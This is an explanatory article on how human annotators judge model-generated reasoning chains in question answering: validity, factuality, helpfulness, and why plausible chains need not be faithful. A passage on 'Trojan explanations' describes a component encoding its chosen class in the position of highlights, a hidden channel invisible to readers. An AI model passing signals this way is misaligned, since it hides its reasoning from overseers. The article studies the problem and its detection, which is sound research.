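# Human evaluation of model-generated reasoning chains in question answering

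## What annotators can be asked about a reasoning chain

A reasoning chain is a sequence of statements or linked facts that a question-answering system offers as leading from the question to its answer. Researchers may ask annotators whether the chain reads as proper English, whether it is true, whether the answer follows from it, or whether it helps. They often recruit annotators on a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

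Human evaluation of reasoning chains is needed because a correct answer is little evidence that the steps given with it are sound. A system can pick the right option from a word association and attach poor reasoning. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) cite a 2024 benchmark in which invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. They also call the field's terminology highly unstandardized. Two studies that report a share of "valid" chains may have asked their annotators different questions, and "helpful" has at least three meanings.

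### Paths, retrieved sentences and free text

The multiple-choice question "In what geological feature will you find fungus growing?" can serve as an example throughout. The options are shower stall, toenails, basement, forest and cave, and the answer is cave. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2020) use it in *Connecting the Dots* to show what background knowledge a system needs. The system has to know that fungus grows in damp places, that caves are damp, and that a cave is a geological feature.

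Wang and colleagues treat a chain as a path through a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a named relation. A path from a question entity e_q to an answer entity e_a has the form {e_q, r_0, e_1, r_1, …, r_(T−1), e_a}, where each r is a relation and T is the number of hops. A one-hop path is a single fact, such as {fungus, AtLocation, cave}. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, and the one in their example lacked the link {cave, IsA, geological feature}, so they trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to generate paths that the graph did not contain.

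A chain can also consist of sentences that a search engine finds in a collection of texts. *Learning to Explain* (Jhamtani and Clark, 2020) defines a chain as a sequence of sentences plus a conclusion, and uses pairs drawn from a corpus of 17 million sentences. For the fungus question, the pair might be "Fungus grows in moist places" and "Caves are moist", with the conclusion "Fungus grows in caves". A person wrote each sentence for some other purpose, so it usually makes sense by itself, but the two may not belong together.

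Most recent work concerns rationales, which are free-text explanations written by a language model. A rationale that comes before the answer is a chain of thought. Rationales have no fixed length or units, so anyone who wants a judgment on each step must first divide the text into steps. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that simple rules, such as one step per sentence, can give steps of very uneven size. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) points out that some commercial reasoning models display only a summary of the text they generated before answering. An annotator who reads the summary is therefore judging a different text from the one the model generated.

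### From readable to valid

The table gives four invented chains, each offered in support of the answer "cave".

| Chain | Grammatical | Connected | Factual | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fungus of grow the moist is cave in than." | No | Cannot judge | Cannot judge | No |
| "Fungus feeds on dead wood. Forests contain a lot of dead wood." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Fungus is a kind of mineral. Minerals form in caves, and a cave is a geological feature." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
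| "Fungus grows in moist places. The inside of a cave is often moist, and a cave is a geological feature." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A chain is grammatical if it is well formed enough for a reader to understand, whether or not it is true. In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) had language models ask and answer their own questions, then showed the results to crowd workers. The workers could label each text grammatical, "not entirely grammatical but understandable", or "completely not understandable". They answered no further questions about texts in the last group, since a reader has to understand a claim to judge whether it is true.

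A chain is connected if it starts at the right entity in the question and ends at the entity in the answer, whether or not the links are true. This needs no human judge. Wang and colleagues checked it with a program and asked people to judge only validity and relevance. The dead-wood chain fails because it ends at forests, although both of its sentences are true. The mineral chain passes. So does a path that links "harmony" to "make peace" through "committing perjury", which Wang and colleagues print as an example from a weaker version of their system.

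Relevance is a looser requirement. Shwartz and colleagues asked whether a text was on topic. The dead-wood chain does well by that standard because it is about fungus and where it grows. Wang and colleagues asked how relevant a path was to the question, on a scale from 1 to 5.

A statement is factual if it is true of the world. Workers in the self-talk study could accept a statement as "factually correct or likely true", which allows everyday generalizations such as the one about moist caves. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish a related criterion, groundedness, which is truth according to the material supplied with the question. They contrast groundedness with validity using the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The step is ungrounded if the supplied text gives 1955, and invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, which implies 1955.

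A chain is valid if its steps hold and a reader would reasonably draw the conclusion from them. A chain of true sentences can still be invalid. Jhamtani and Clark give the example of "Whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals" and "Sponges contain microscopic animals", offered as grounds for "Sponges eat krill and plankton". The two sentences share words with each other and with the conclusion, but a reader could accept both and still have no reason to believe the conclusion.

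Researchers define validity differently. Jhamtani and Clark count a chain as valid if "a person would reasonably conclude" the answer from it. Read strictly, that standard would admit the mineral chain, since anyone who believed that fungus is a mineral and that minerals form in caves could well conclude that fungus forms there. Wang and colleagues simply asked how valid a path was. Some of the metrics that Lee and Hockenmaier survey require each step to follow from the earlier ones, while others require only that it not contradict them. "Fungus grows in moist places. Bats sleep in caves" would meet only the weaker requirement. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask for steps that are correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat judgment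 against a rubric as a weaker fallback, but often no mechanical check exists for a question like the one about fungus.

Annotators can also disagree about whether an omitted step matters. If the valid chain left out its remark about moisture inside caves, most readers would supply it without noticing, but a strict annotator might object. Lee and Hockenmaier assess such omissions under a separate criterion, coherence, which they consider more subjective than the others. They cite the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

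Typically several people, often three, rate each chain, and researchers take the majority vote or the mean score. They may also report an agreement statistic such as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

Perceived helpfulness is an annotator's opinion of whether a chain gives useful information for answering the question. Shwartz and colleagues measured it by asking annotators whether a text added helpful information, without checking whether the text made a difference to anyone.

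Measured utility is the change in people's own accuracy when they see the chain. Measuring it requires an experiment in which some people answer with the chain and others without it. The result can be higher or lower than readers' opinions of the chain suggest. A reader who already knows that fungus grows in caves may call the valid chain helpful, even though they would have answered correctly without it. The mineral chain is false, but it could well raise accuracy on this question because it ends at the correct option. The dead-wood chain could lower accuracy by leading readers to choose "forest", even though both its sentences are true.

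Predictive effect is the change in the model's answer when it is given the chain. The self-talk study counted a text as "useful" if it was the one the model used and the model answered incorrectly without it but correctly with it. This definition doesn't involve human judgment. Shwartz and colleagues then showed the same texts to annotators, who found fewer than half of the understandable ones helpful.

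There is also a graded version. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a quantity that compares two models, g, trained to predict the answer a from the question q and a text t, and g′, trained to predict it from the question alone:

log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

If the probability of "cave" were 0.3 without the chain and 0.6 with it, the chain would raise the log probability by log 2, or one bit. Lee and Hockenmaier classify this as "utility", meaning a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Their utility is therefore a kind of predictive effect and involves no human reader.

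### Plausibility and faithfulness

All the criteria so far concern the chain, its readers, or the answer that comes out. Whether the chain describes how the model arrived at its answer is a separate matter. Later work mostly cites the version of this distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. They argue that human judgment of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

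They reason that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. Annotators have the text and their own idea of good reasoning, but they cannot see the model's computation. Suppose one model answers "cave" because "geological feature" and "cave" often occurred together in its training text, and ignores the fungus altogether. Another model does combine a fact about fungus with a fact about moisture. Both write out the valid chain from the table. The chain accurately describes only the second model's computation, but annotators see the same words in both cases, so even more annotators or better-trained ones would have no basis for rating them differently.

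A chain may also reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect, a point Nwadike and colleagues make about validity. If a model answers "forest" and gives the dead-wood chain, the chain may accurately describe its computation, but an annotator who knows the answer is "cave" will mark it down. Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring faithfulness against human-provided correct labels. They argue that an explanation method should also work on a model's mistakes, and that such labels bring in a human view of what the model should have done.

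Measured utility is no better as a substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights are arbitrary by design. They benefit because how good an explanation looks correlates with whether the model is right.

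Explanations that are convincing but inaccurate are dangerous in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasons. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that training on human feedback, among other things, enables language models to produce text that resembles human reasoning. Their position paper does not measure this effect, but if they are right, we should expect such models to produce convincing rationales whether or not those rationales are faithful. A high rating would then be poor evidence of faithfulness.

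The argument implies that annotators cannot judge faithfulness from the text, though some researchers have asked them for faithfulness labels anyway. Researchers can still learn about faithfulness by experimenting on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that strictly faithful explanations would probably never be found, and they asked for measures of how faithful a method is, which could show when it is faithful enough for a given use.

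Some confusion comes only from the word "faithfulness." According to Lee and Hockenmaier, researchers working on generated text most often use it to mean consistency with the question or with earlier steps. Annotators can judge this consistency because they have the question and the steps in front of them.

### Why predictive effect is not faithfulness

A chain can change the model's answer without containing the reasoning behind the new answer, as the self-talk study shows. Its model inserts each answer option into a passage of text, computes the passage's probability, and chooses the option with the most probable passage. Adding "Caves are dark" gives no information about fungus, but it could make the word "cave" more probable later in the passage and so change the model's choice. Shwartz and colleagues note that seemingly unhelpful texts may work through such lexical cues.

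Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a more general form of the problem called the Trojan explanation, a text that carries information in a way its reader does not expect. They studied systems in which one component highlights part of a document and another classifies the document from the highlighted words alone. The first component could choose the class itself and encode it in the position of the highlights, for example by marking words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another. To test for such a signal, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlights with the words removed. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, it reached 69.11% accuracy for one of the systems. They concede that this does not prove the original systems used the signal, only that there was no guarantee against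 it.

Training results support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes, giving them a search algorithm's step-by-step record along with each solution. For some models, they swapped the records between mazes, so the steps had no bearing on the problem. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Training a model on such steps is different from supplying a chain to a finished model, and solving mazes is very different from question answering. But the experiment shows that intermediate text can accompany better answers even when its content is wrong for the problem.

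The content of a chain can still matter. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wenlong Wang, 2026) compared shorter and longer chains from the same model on the same question, across 25 models. Extra length mostly left accuracy unchanged, and where accuracy improved, the gain was associated with text that checked or validated the work.

A better test is to change one step and check for a specific result. Nwadike and colleagues propose that if a model depends on its steps, altering one that should affect the solution should predictably alter the answer. For example, replacing "moist" with "dry" in the sentence about caves should make a model that uses the stated inference less confident in "cave". If its confidence doesn't drop, the chain is weak evidence about the computation. Even with this test, researchers can disagree about what a faithful chain has to mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought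 Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examines cases in which researchers insert a hint into the question and the chain of thought never mentions it. The paper separates the hint's direct effect, which remains when the chain is held fixed, from its indirect effect, which passes through the chain. On this account, a hint can affect the answer through a chain that doesn't mention it, so the omission doesn't show that the chain was written after the fact.

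*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can respond differently from one run to the next.

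## Generated paths between question and answer entities

Wang and colleagues tested a strong and a weak version of their path generator. On one dataset, the two versions scored almost the same on the researchers' automatic check for connected paths, but human raters found a large difference in validity.

The generator was trained on random walks through ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday facts. Each walk starts at one concept and follows one to three links. The walks exclude relations that carry little information, such as RelatedTo and Synonym, and use each relation at most once. For the Global version, walks could start anywhere in the graph, which gave about 2.8 million paths, and most of these were used to fine-tune GPT-2. The Scratch version has the same architecture but started from random weights, so it lacks what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text.

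The training text for each path begins with the path's final entity, so the model learns to fill in the links between a known start and end. For the fungus question, the input would be "cave", a separator and "fungus". The system also generates a path to every other option, including "toenails".

The table gives the main results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

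| | CommonsenseQA, Global | CommonsenseQA, Scratch | OpenBookQA, Global | OpenBookQA, Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths that connect the two entities (%) | 97.33 | 91.16 | 96.03 | 96.01 |
| Paths with a link that ConceptNet lacks (%) | 75.82 | 58.18 | 78.93 | 53.81 |
| Human validity score (rescaled mean) | 89.20 | 60.13 | 84.93 | 53.73 |
| Human relevance score (rescaled mean) | 87.53 | 70.53 | 88.13 | 74.00 |

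The connection rates are high partly because the generator receives the destination as input. On OpenBookQA, both versions connect about 96% of their pairs, but their validity scores are 31 points apart. Scratch scores 10 to 20 points higher on relevance than on validity, which suggests that many of its paths were on topic but wrong.

Wang and colleagues also use "valid" for two automatic measures: the share of entities that exist in ConceptNet and the share of relations that come from its list. All the results lie between 97% and 100%, but these measures check only vocabulary, so a false path can pass both. To assess truth, a separate model scores each link that ConceptNet lacks from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 is meant to indicate a true link. Global scored higher than Scratch on this measure, as it did with human evaluators, but Scratch still averaged 0.53 on CommonsenseQA and 0.51 on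 OpenBookQA.

### Connected paths that are false or empty

The perjury path mentioned earlier comes from Scratch. The question asks what you should try to do with the world if you want harmony, and the full path is:

{harmony, _UsedFor, committing perjury, Causes, make peace}

The underscore reverses a relation, so the path means that perjury serves harmony and causes people to make peace. Global's path for the same question goes through "make better world", which has harmony as its goal and peace as a prerequisite.

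Another question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. In Scratch's path, a magazine is a magazine, and magazines are found in a bookstore. Both links are true, but the first is a tautology, so the two-hop path contains only one fact. Global's first link is "a magazine is a book", which Wang and colleagues consider more helpful, though a strict annotator could call it false. Global's path for a question about what leads someone to go to bed is also doubtful. It links bed to sleeping and then gives sleepiness as an effect of sleeping, which reverses cause and effect.

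Even a path made only of true links may fail to single out the answer. The options in the magazine question include a doctor, a market and a train station, and magazines are found in all of them. The phrase about other printed works decides the question, but neither path reflects it. Knowing that magazines are found in bookstores gives a reader no reason to choose the bookstore over the train station. Such a path does not meet the definition of validity given earlier. The annotators' question was only "How valid are the paths?", so some may have judged the links and others how well the path supported the answer.

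It is also unclear how many of the rated paths led to correct answers. Wang and colleagues describe the sample as paths for different pairs of question and choice entities, so it may include paths to wrong options. A path from fungus to toenails could deserve a high validity score even if toenails is the wrong answer, since fungus does grow there.

### What a validity score of 89.20 means

For each version and dataset, three annotators rated 50 randomly chosen paths from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Very"). Each human figure in the table is therefore based on 150 ratings, which Wang and colleagues averaged and scaled "to be percentage-based". They don't give the scaling formula or report any measure of agreement between the annotators.

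The human scores appear to be mean ratings divided by 5. The sum of 150 whole-number ratings, divided by 150 and then by 5, is a multiple of 1/750, and seven of the eight scores fit this after rounding. For example, 89.20% is 669/750 and 60.13% is 451/750. The exception, 87.53, falls between two possible values and could be a misprint or the result of a missing rating. If the scale instead ran from 0% for a rating of 1 to 100% for a rating of 5, the scores would be multiples of 1/600, and only 74.00 would fit. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but such a close fit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

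On that reading, 89.20 is a mean rating of 4.46 and 84.93 is 4.25. Scratch's 60.13 is almost exactly 3, the midpoint of the scale, and its 53.73 is 2.69. The lowest possible score is 20, because a path that everyone rated 1 would get 20%. The gap between the versions is about 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is hard to attribute to the small sample.

These figures are mean ratings printed as percentages, not shares of valid paths. A share of 50 paths must be a multiple of 2%, and only 74.00 is one. A mean of 4.46 could arise if every rating was a 4 or a 5, or if 40 of the 150 ratings were a 3 and nearly all the rest were a 5. The share of valid paths would be quite different in these two cases, so it generally can't be worked out from a mean printed as a percentage.

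### Studies that report shares

*Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs* (Paul and Frank, 2019) reports results as proportions. Its system reads short stories and predicts which need explains a character's feelings. In one story, Timmy waits for hours to renew his driver's license and drives home "after an exhausting day". The need is rest, and the path goes from "exhausting" through "fatigue" to "rest". The system takes its paths directly from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph, and ranks them by how central their concepts are in the part of the graph around the story.

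Three expert raters judged paths for 50 story sentences. A path scored +2 if it supplied the missing link between the sentence and the need, and +1 if only part of it did. It scored 0 if it was irrelevant but its endpoints had a relevant relation to each other, and −1 if it was completely irrelevant. By majority vote, 34% of the paths were relevant and another 24% were partly relevant. Agreement between raters was good, with a kappa of 0.76.

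Connected but invalid paths get their own rating, 0. Paul and Frank show one path, for a story about a school art club, that links curiosity to art because curiosity is related to cats and cats are located at art. The paths they selected for rating all contained the correct need, so even the 42% that failed included it.

The 34% for extracted paths and the 89.20 for generated paths cannot be compared directly, because one is a share and the other a rescaled mean, and the tasks and the annotators' questions differed too. *CO-NNECT* (Becker, Korfhage and colleagues, 2021) allows a fairer comparison, because the same annotators rated extracted and generated paths on one scale. The paths were meant to state the unspoken knowledge that connects two sentences in an argument. Two annotators with a background in linguistics rated each path from "very relevant" to "misleading", and an expert settled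 their disagreements.

For a collection of short argumentative texts, annotators rated 58% of the paths extracted by Paul and Frank's method as relevant or very relevant. The figure was 77% for paths from COMET, a generator based on GPT-2, and 89% for single links from a model that only predicts the relation between two given concepts. Results on a set of online debates were nearly identical.

These rates cover only the sentence pairs for which a method found a path. In the argumentative texts, COMET found one for 64% of pairs and the extraction method for 88%. Multiplying each by its relevance rate gives a relevant path for about 49% of all pairs with COMET and 51% with extraction, so COMET's advantage disappears. The single-link model found a link for 74% of pairs and still leads, with a relevant link for about 66% of all pairs.

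The extracted paths were weak partly because many of their relations were vague. About 71% of their links were RelatedTo, a relation Wang and colleagues had excluded from their training data. One path joins "facebook" to "data" through "book". When Becker and colleagues replaced vague relations with specific ones wherever their model could predict one, the share of relevant paths rose only from 58% to 64%. Many vague relations remained, but the intermediate concepts also weakened the paths.

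COMET's longer paths had the same problem with intermediate concepts. The annotators compared ten of them from each dataset with a direct link between the same two concepts. In the argumentative texts, all ten included an irrelevant or uninformative concept, and five included a misleading one. The annotators preferred the direct link in nine of the ten cases on each dataset. The samples are tiny and include only pairs for which the other model had already found a direct link, so the longer paths had little to add.

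A relevant path may also be unnecessary. *Commonsense for Generative Multi-Hop Question Answering Tasks* (2018) reports a manual analysis of whether each of 50 questions about stories needed outside knowledge and whether the selected ConceptNet relations were relevant to it. The relations were relevant for 48% of the questions, a figure that includes 14% for which the reader needed no outside knowledge.

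### Grammar, relevance and helpfulness on one sample

None of these studies evaluated whether paths were grammatical, because a path is a list of concepts and relations. Grammar becomes relevant when a system turns its paths into sentences. *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020) used ConceptNet paths to help GPT-2 explain why a statement such as "He eats his chips with toothpaste" makes no sense. Five annotators compared 100 of these explanations with ones that GPT-2 wrote without paths. They found the path-based explanation more reasonable in 40% of cases and less reasonable in 27%. Such a comparison ranks the two systems but doesn't show how often either one's explanations are reasonable. The annotators agreed less on fluency (kappa of 0.245) than on reasonableness (0.429).

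*TSGP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to measuring grammar, correct linking and helpfulness together in question answering. It used GPT-2 to write short statements of background knowledge for multiple-choice questions. Human evaluators judged whether each statement was grammatical, whether it was relevant to the topic or a concept in the question, and whether it helped, directly or indirectly, to answer the question. Relevance is a weaker test than correct linking, since the dead-wood chain would pass it. The evaluators also did not rate truth separately, and the third criterion measures perceived helpfulness.

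### How a path enters the answer

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 68.69% to 72.68% when they added generated paths to RoBERTa-large, a text-encoding model. This gain alone may not show that the system uses the paths.

RoBERTa-large first turns the question and one answer option into a vector c. The generator writes a path for each pair of question and option entities, and the system averages GPT-2's internal states over the text of that path to get a vector p. It then combines all the path vectors into one vector k, in which each path has a weight α_p that depends on c:

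s_p = cᵀ tanh(W p + b)

α_p = exp(s_p) / Σ_p′ exp(s_p′)

k = Σ_p α_p p

A final layer scores the option from both vectors joined together, and the option with the highest score becomes the answer:

score(q, a) = W_cls · [c; k] + b_cls

So the final layer receives a blend of averaged internal states in which the separate steps of a path are no longer distinct. A large α_p means that a path contributed heavily to k, but it doesn't show that the path's meaning affected the score or that k mattered much compared with c.

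The 72.68% result also comes from a version called Full, which adds a vector built from paths retrieved directly from ConceptNet. Global alone reached 71.55%. Even that smaller gain may not come from the reasoning in the paths. The text of each path includes both entities, so p carries some of what GPT-2 has learned about fungus and caves, regardless of how the path connects them. Scratch reached 68.75%, almost the same as using no paths. This could mean that poor paths don't help, but Scratch also lacks GPT-2's earlier training, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

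Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), two of whom had also worked on the path generator, tested this more directly in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained question-answering systems with ConceptNet, froze them, and then altered every link in the graph, for instance by swapping relations or attaching concepts to unrelated ones. One of the systems combined retrieved paths by attention, much as in the equations above. Extensive changes to the graph had little or no effect on performance. *SalKG* (2021) reports a similar result for one of its systems, whose performance fell by less than 1% when the researchers shuffled the graph's relation labels. That system could ignore the graph altogether, which may be why the drop was so small. Neither study tested Wang and colleagues' generator directly, but both show that a system can have paths available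 without depending on what they mean.

Paul and Frank found some evidence on the other side when they compared their ranked paths with randomly chosen ones. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 39.21 with the ranked paths, 36.57 with the random ones and 37.70 with no paths. The choice of paths therefore mattered on average, but individual predictions could still go wrong. They show a case in which the ranking found a relevant path but the model attended to others.

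Researchers can test whether a path mattered by removing it and running the system again. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) does this with a system that answers exam questions using a knowledge graph, removing single concepts, single links or stretches of three concepts. Removing a stretch influenced the output most in 57 of 128 examples from a medical question set and in 23 of 37 from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. These counts only compare kinds of removal, so they don't give the share of answers that depended on a path.

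## Generated knowledge that changed the model's answer

In the self-talk study, Shwartz and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate texts that had turned the model's wrong answer into a right one. The workers found only about 40% of the understandable texts helpful. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar study with larger models. Its annotators judged that 93% of the texts that corrected an answer were helpful. The two studies differed in how the texts were generated, selected and rated, so the gap may have several causes.

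### How self-talk chooses a text

Self-talk generates texts called clarifications. A language model completes a fixed question opening, such as "What is the purpose of", with up to six tokens (words or pieces of words), then completes a matching answer opening with up to ten. For a puzzle about whether Brett or Ian found a job less quickly after graduating, the model produced "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs". The system generates five questions for each opening and ten answers for each question, and discards malformed ones. Nobody trained the model to generate sensible questions or truthful answers.

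A language model then scores the sentence containing each answer option by its cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits needed to predict each token from the ones before it:

CE(t_1 … t_n) = −(1/n) Σ_i log₂ p(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1))

A low loss means that the model finds the text likely. With a list CL of clarifications, it adds each one in turn to the option's sentence, and the option keeps the lowest loss it reaches:

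score(a_i) = min_(cl ∈ CL) CE(opt_i + cl)

Each option can therefore use a different clarification. The option with the lowest score wins, so a single clarification decides the answer.

Suppose the system must choose between "You will find fungus growing in a forest" and "You will find fungus growing in a cave". It has two clarifications, including the uninformative "Caves are dark" discussed earlier. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

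| Text added | Loss with "forest" | Loss with "cave" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24/8 = 3.00 | 26/8 = 3.25 |
| "Fungus needs moisture." | 36/11 = 3.27 | 38/11 = 3.45 |
| "Caves are dark." | 39/11 = 3.55 | 32/11 = 2.91 |

Without clarifications, the system picks "forest". With them, the best (lowest) score is 3.27 for "forest" and 2.91 for "cave", so the answer changes to "cave". "Caves are dark" adds only 6 bits to the sentence about a cave, which has just mentioned the word "cave", but 15 bits to the sentence about a forest. The clarification counts as useful because it corrected the model's answer. If the system had also generated "Forests are green", the same effect could have preserved the wrong answer.

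The clarification's own words count toward the average too. A bland, predictable clarification therefore has an advantage over one that is informative but surprising.

Shwartz and colleagues also took clarifications from ConceptNet, COMeT and Google's counts of short word sequences. The ConceptNet and Google texts are designed to link a word from the question or its context to a word from an answer option, so they share a word with that option. One question asks what happened after Islam became popular in a region, and a wrong option is "they drank alcohol". The passage contains the word "brotherhood", and ConceptNet supplied a text linking brotherhood to alcohol because both are likely to be found in a fraternity house. With this text added, the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

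### What crowd workers thought of the useful clarifications

The human study covered five of the six tasks, because the other was too small. For each combination of task and source, Shwartz and colleagues sampled up to 50 clarifications that had corrected the model's answer. They had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate each one and took the majority rating. The workers had to live in the US, the UK or Canada and have a 99% approval rate on at least 5,000 earlier tasks.

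Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.43. Workers agreed least on whether a clarification was factually correct, with pairs giving the same answer only 60.41% of the time. Choosing yes or no at random would produce 50% agreement, so the factual labels on individual clarifications deserve little trust.

Most clarifications were at least understandable. Workers considered most of the understandable ones relevant and about 60% factually correct, but only about 40% helpful. The published breakdown suggests that even fewer were helpful. Of its 40 helpfulness rates for combinations of task and source, only five exceed 40%, and the unweighted average of all 40 is 28%. The paper does not explain the difference. The rates for ConceptNet ranged from 0% on questions about time to 34.5% on CommonsenseQA, and the rates for the largest GPT-2 model ranged from 24% to 50%.

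One of the useful clarifications shows why a worker might hesitate. In the sentence to complete, the speaker prefers the zoo to the aquarium in summer because one of them is inside. The clarification defines a zoo as an area where people can see captive animals. This is true and on topic, but it applies equally to an aquarium and doesn't indicate which of the two is indoors.

Shwartz and colleagues examined a sample of clarifications that workers had called relevant but unhelpful. In 53.33% of cases, the clarification answered an unhelpful question. It was correct but unhelpful in 20% and factually incorrect in 16.67%. In 10%, it was somewhat helpful, but the workers had apparently found it too trivial to count. In another 10%, the question had no proper answer. The shares add up to 110%, so some cases probably fell into two categories. The authors mostly agreed with the workers, though by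 this check the workers were sometimes too strict.

### Clarifications that spoiled a right answer

Shwartz and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which a clarification turned a right answer into a wrong one, without crowd workers. They took up to 25 such clarifications from the best setup for each task and sorted them into types themselves. Most were off topic, nonsensical, or relevant but insufficient to settle the question. In 12.4% of cases, the clarification led to an alternative answer that they also considered correct. For example, the clarification for a question about what people usually feel when they fall in love was "Suffering from unrequited love".

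The paper's conclusion states that 12% of the harmful clarifications and about 60% of the useful ones were factually correct. But the 12% appears to be the share that led to alternative correct answers. Some clarifications in the other categories were also true, so the two figures aren't comparable.

A harmful clarification can look much like a useful one. In another sentence, unvaccinated children annoy one of two women, and the model must decide which woman believed that vaccines cause autism. The clarification defined autism as involving problems with social interaction and communication. Like the zoo definition, it is on topic but cannot settle the question, yet it accompanied a change to the wrong answer rather than the right one. Workers never rated the harmful clarifications, so we don't know whether they would have called 40% of those helpful too.

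The average effect of adding clarifications doesn't match the workers' opinions either. On CommonsenseQA, clarifications from language models lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. Yet workers rated an average of about 42% of the useful clarifications for that task as helpful, the highest rate of any task with a full set of ratings.

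### Statements written by GPT-3

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed question openings with worked examples. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, five questions from a task, each with a statement of background knowledge. GPT-3 then wrote up to 20 statements for each new question. Each example statement had to make the reasoning explicit without giving away the answer. For "Penguins have [blank] wings", the statement "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." was suitable, but "Penguins have two wings" was not because it gave away the answer.

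A second model reads the question alone and then with each statement in front of it. In the human study, this was T5-11b, a model from Google with 11 billion parameters and no training on the tasks. If q_0 is the question alone and q_1 to q_M are the versions with a statement, an option's score depends on the version that favours it most:

p(a | q, K) ∝ max_(0≤m≤M) p(a | q_m)

As in self-talk, a single text determines the answer. But here the probability covers only the words of the answer, and the probabilities of all the options add up to 1, so a statement has no advantage from being predictable itself. The model can also answer from the question alone if no statement makes it more confident.

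A corrected answer counts the same whether the model's probabilities changed slightly or almost completely reversed. For "an easel can have [blank] or four legs", T5 gave "two" and "three" a probability of 0.45 each and chose "two". Given the statement "A tripod is a kind of easel", it gave "three" 0.46 and chose that. A different model rated the claim that golfers try to get a higher point total than others as almost certainly true. Given the statement "The player with the lowest score wins", it rated the claim as almost certainly false.

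For the human study, Liu and colleagues used NumerSense, in which the missing word is a number or "no", and QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options. They sampled up to 50 selected statements per dataset, all of which had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Two experts in language processing labelled the statements without knowing the direction of the change. Their kappa was 0.57.

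The experts considered nearly all the statements grammatical and relevant, 83% factual, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. These figures mix corrections with new errors, and the percentages imply that about 70% of the sample were corrections. The split by effect is more informative:

| Effect on T5 | Helpful | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 93% | Not reported | Not reported |
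| Right answer became wrong | 21% | 39% | 40% |

The last figure, which is the remainder after the other two, means that the experts judged about four in ten of the misleading statements neutral, yet T5's answer changed from right to wrong when they were added. About a fifth of the misleading statements supported the right answer, and T5 still switched to a wrong one. Factual accuracy did matter, however, since 95% of the statements that were helpful and corrected the model were factual, while 86% of those that were harmful and misled it were not.

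The contrast between 93% and 21% is stronger evidence than self-talk's crowd study, which had no misleading texts for comparison. It shows that T5's answers mostly changed in the direction people would expect from the text. It doesn't show how often a helpful statement changes an answer, because the sample excluded statements that left a wrong answer unchanged.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *LINKED*, give names to all four possible outcomes.

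| Answer without the text | Answer with the text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Useful |
| Right | Right | Harmless |
| Wrong | Wrong | Useless |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful |

They used these labels to train a filter for knowledge written by GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Their results also show that accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. When GPT-3.5 wrote chains of thought for WinoGrande, a set of two-option sentence puzzles, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.6% to 69.2%. But the other scores in the paper imply that it corrected about 46% of its earlier wrong answers and changed about 21% of its right answers to wrong ones. Some of these changes may be due to randomness in how GPT-3.5 generates answers. Still, a researcher who sampled only the corrections could collect many convincing examples from a method that didn't improve overall accuracy.

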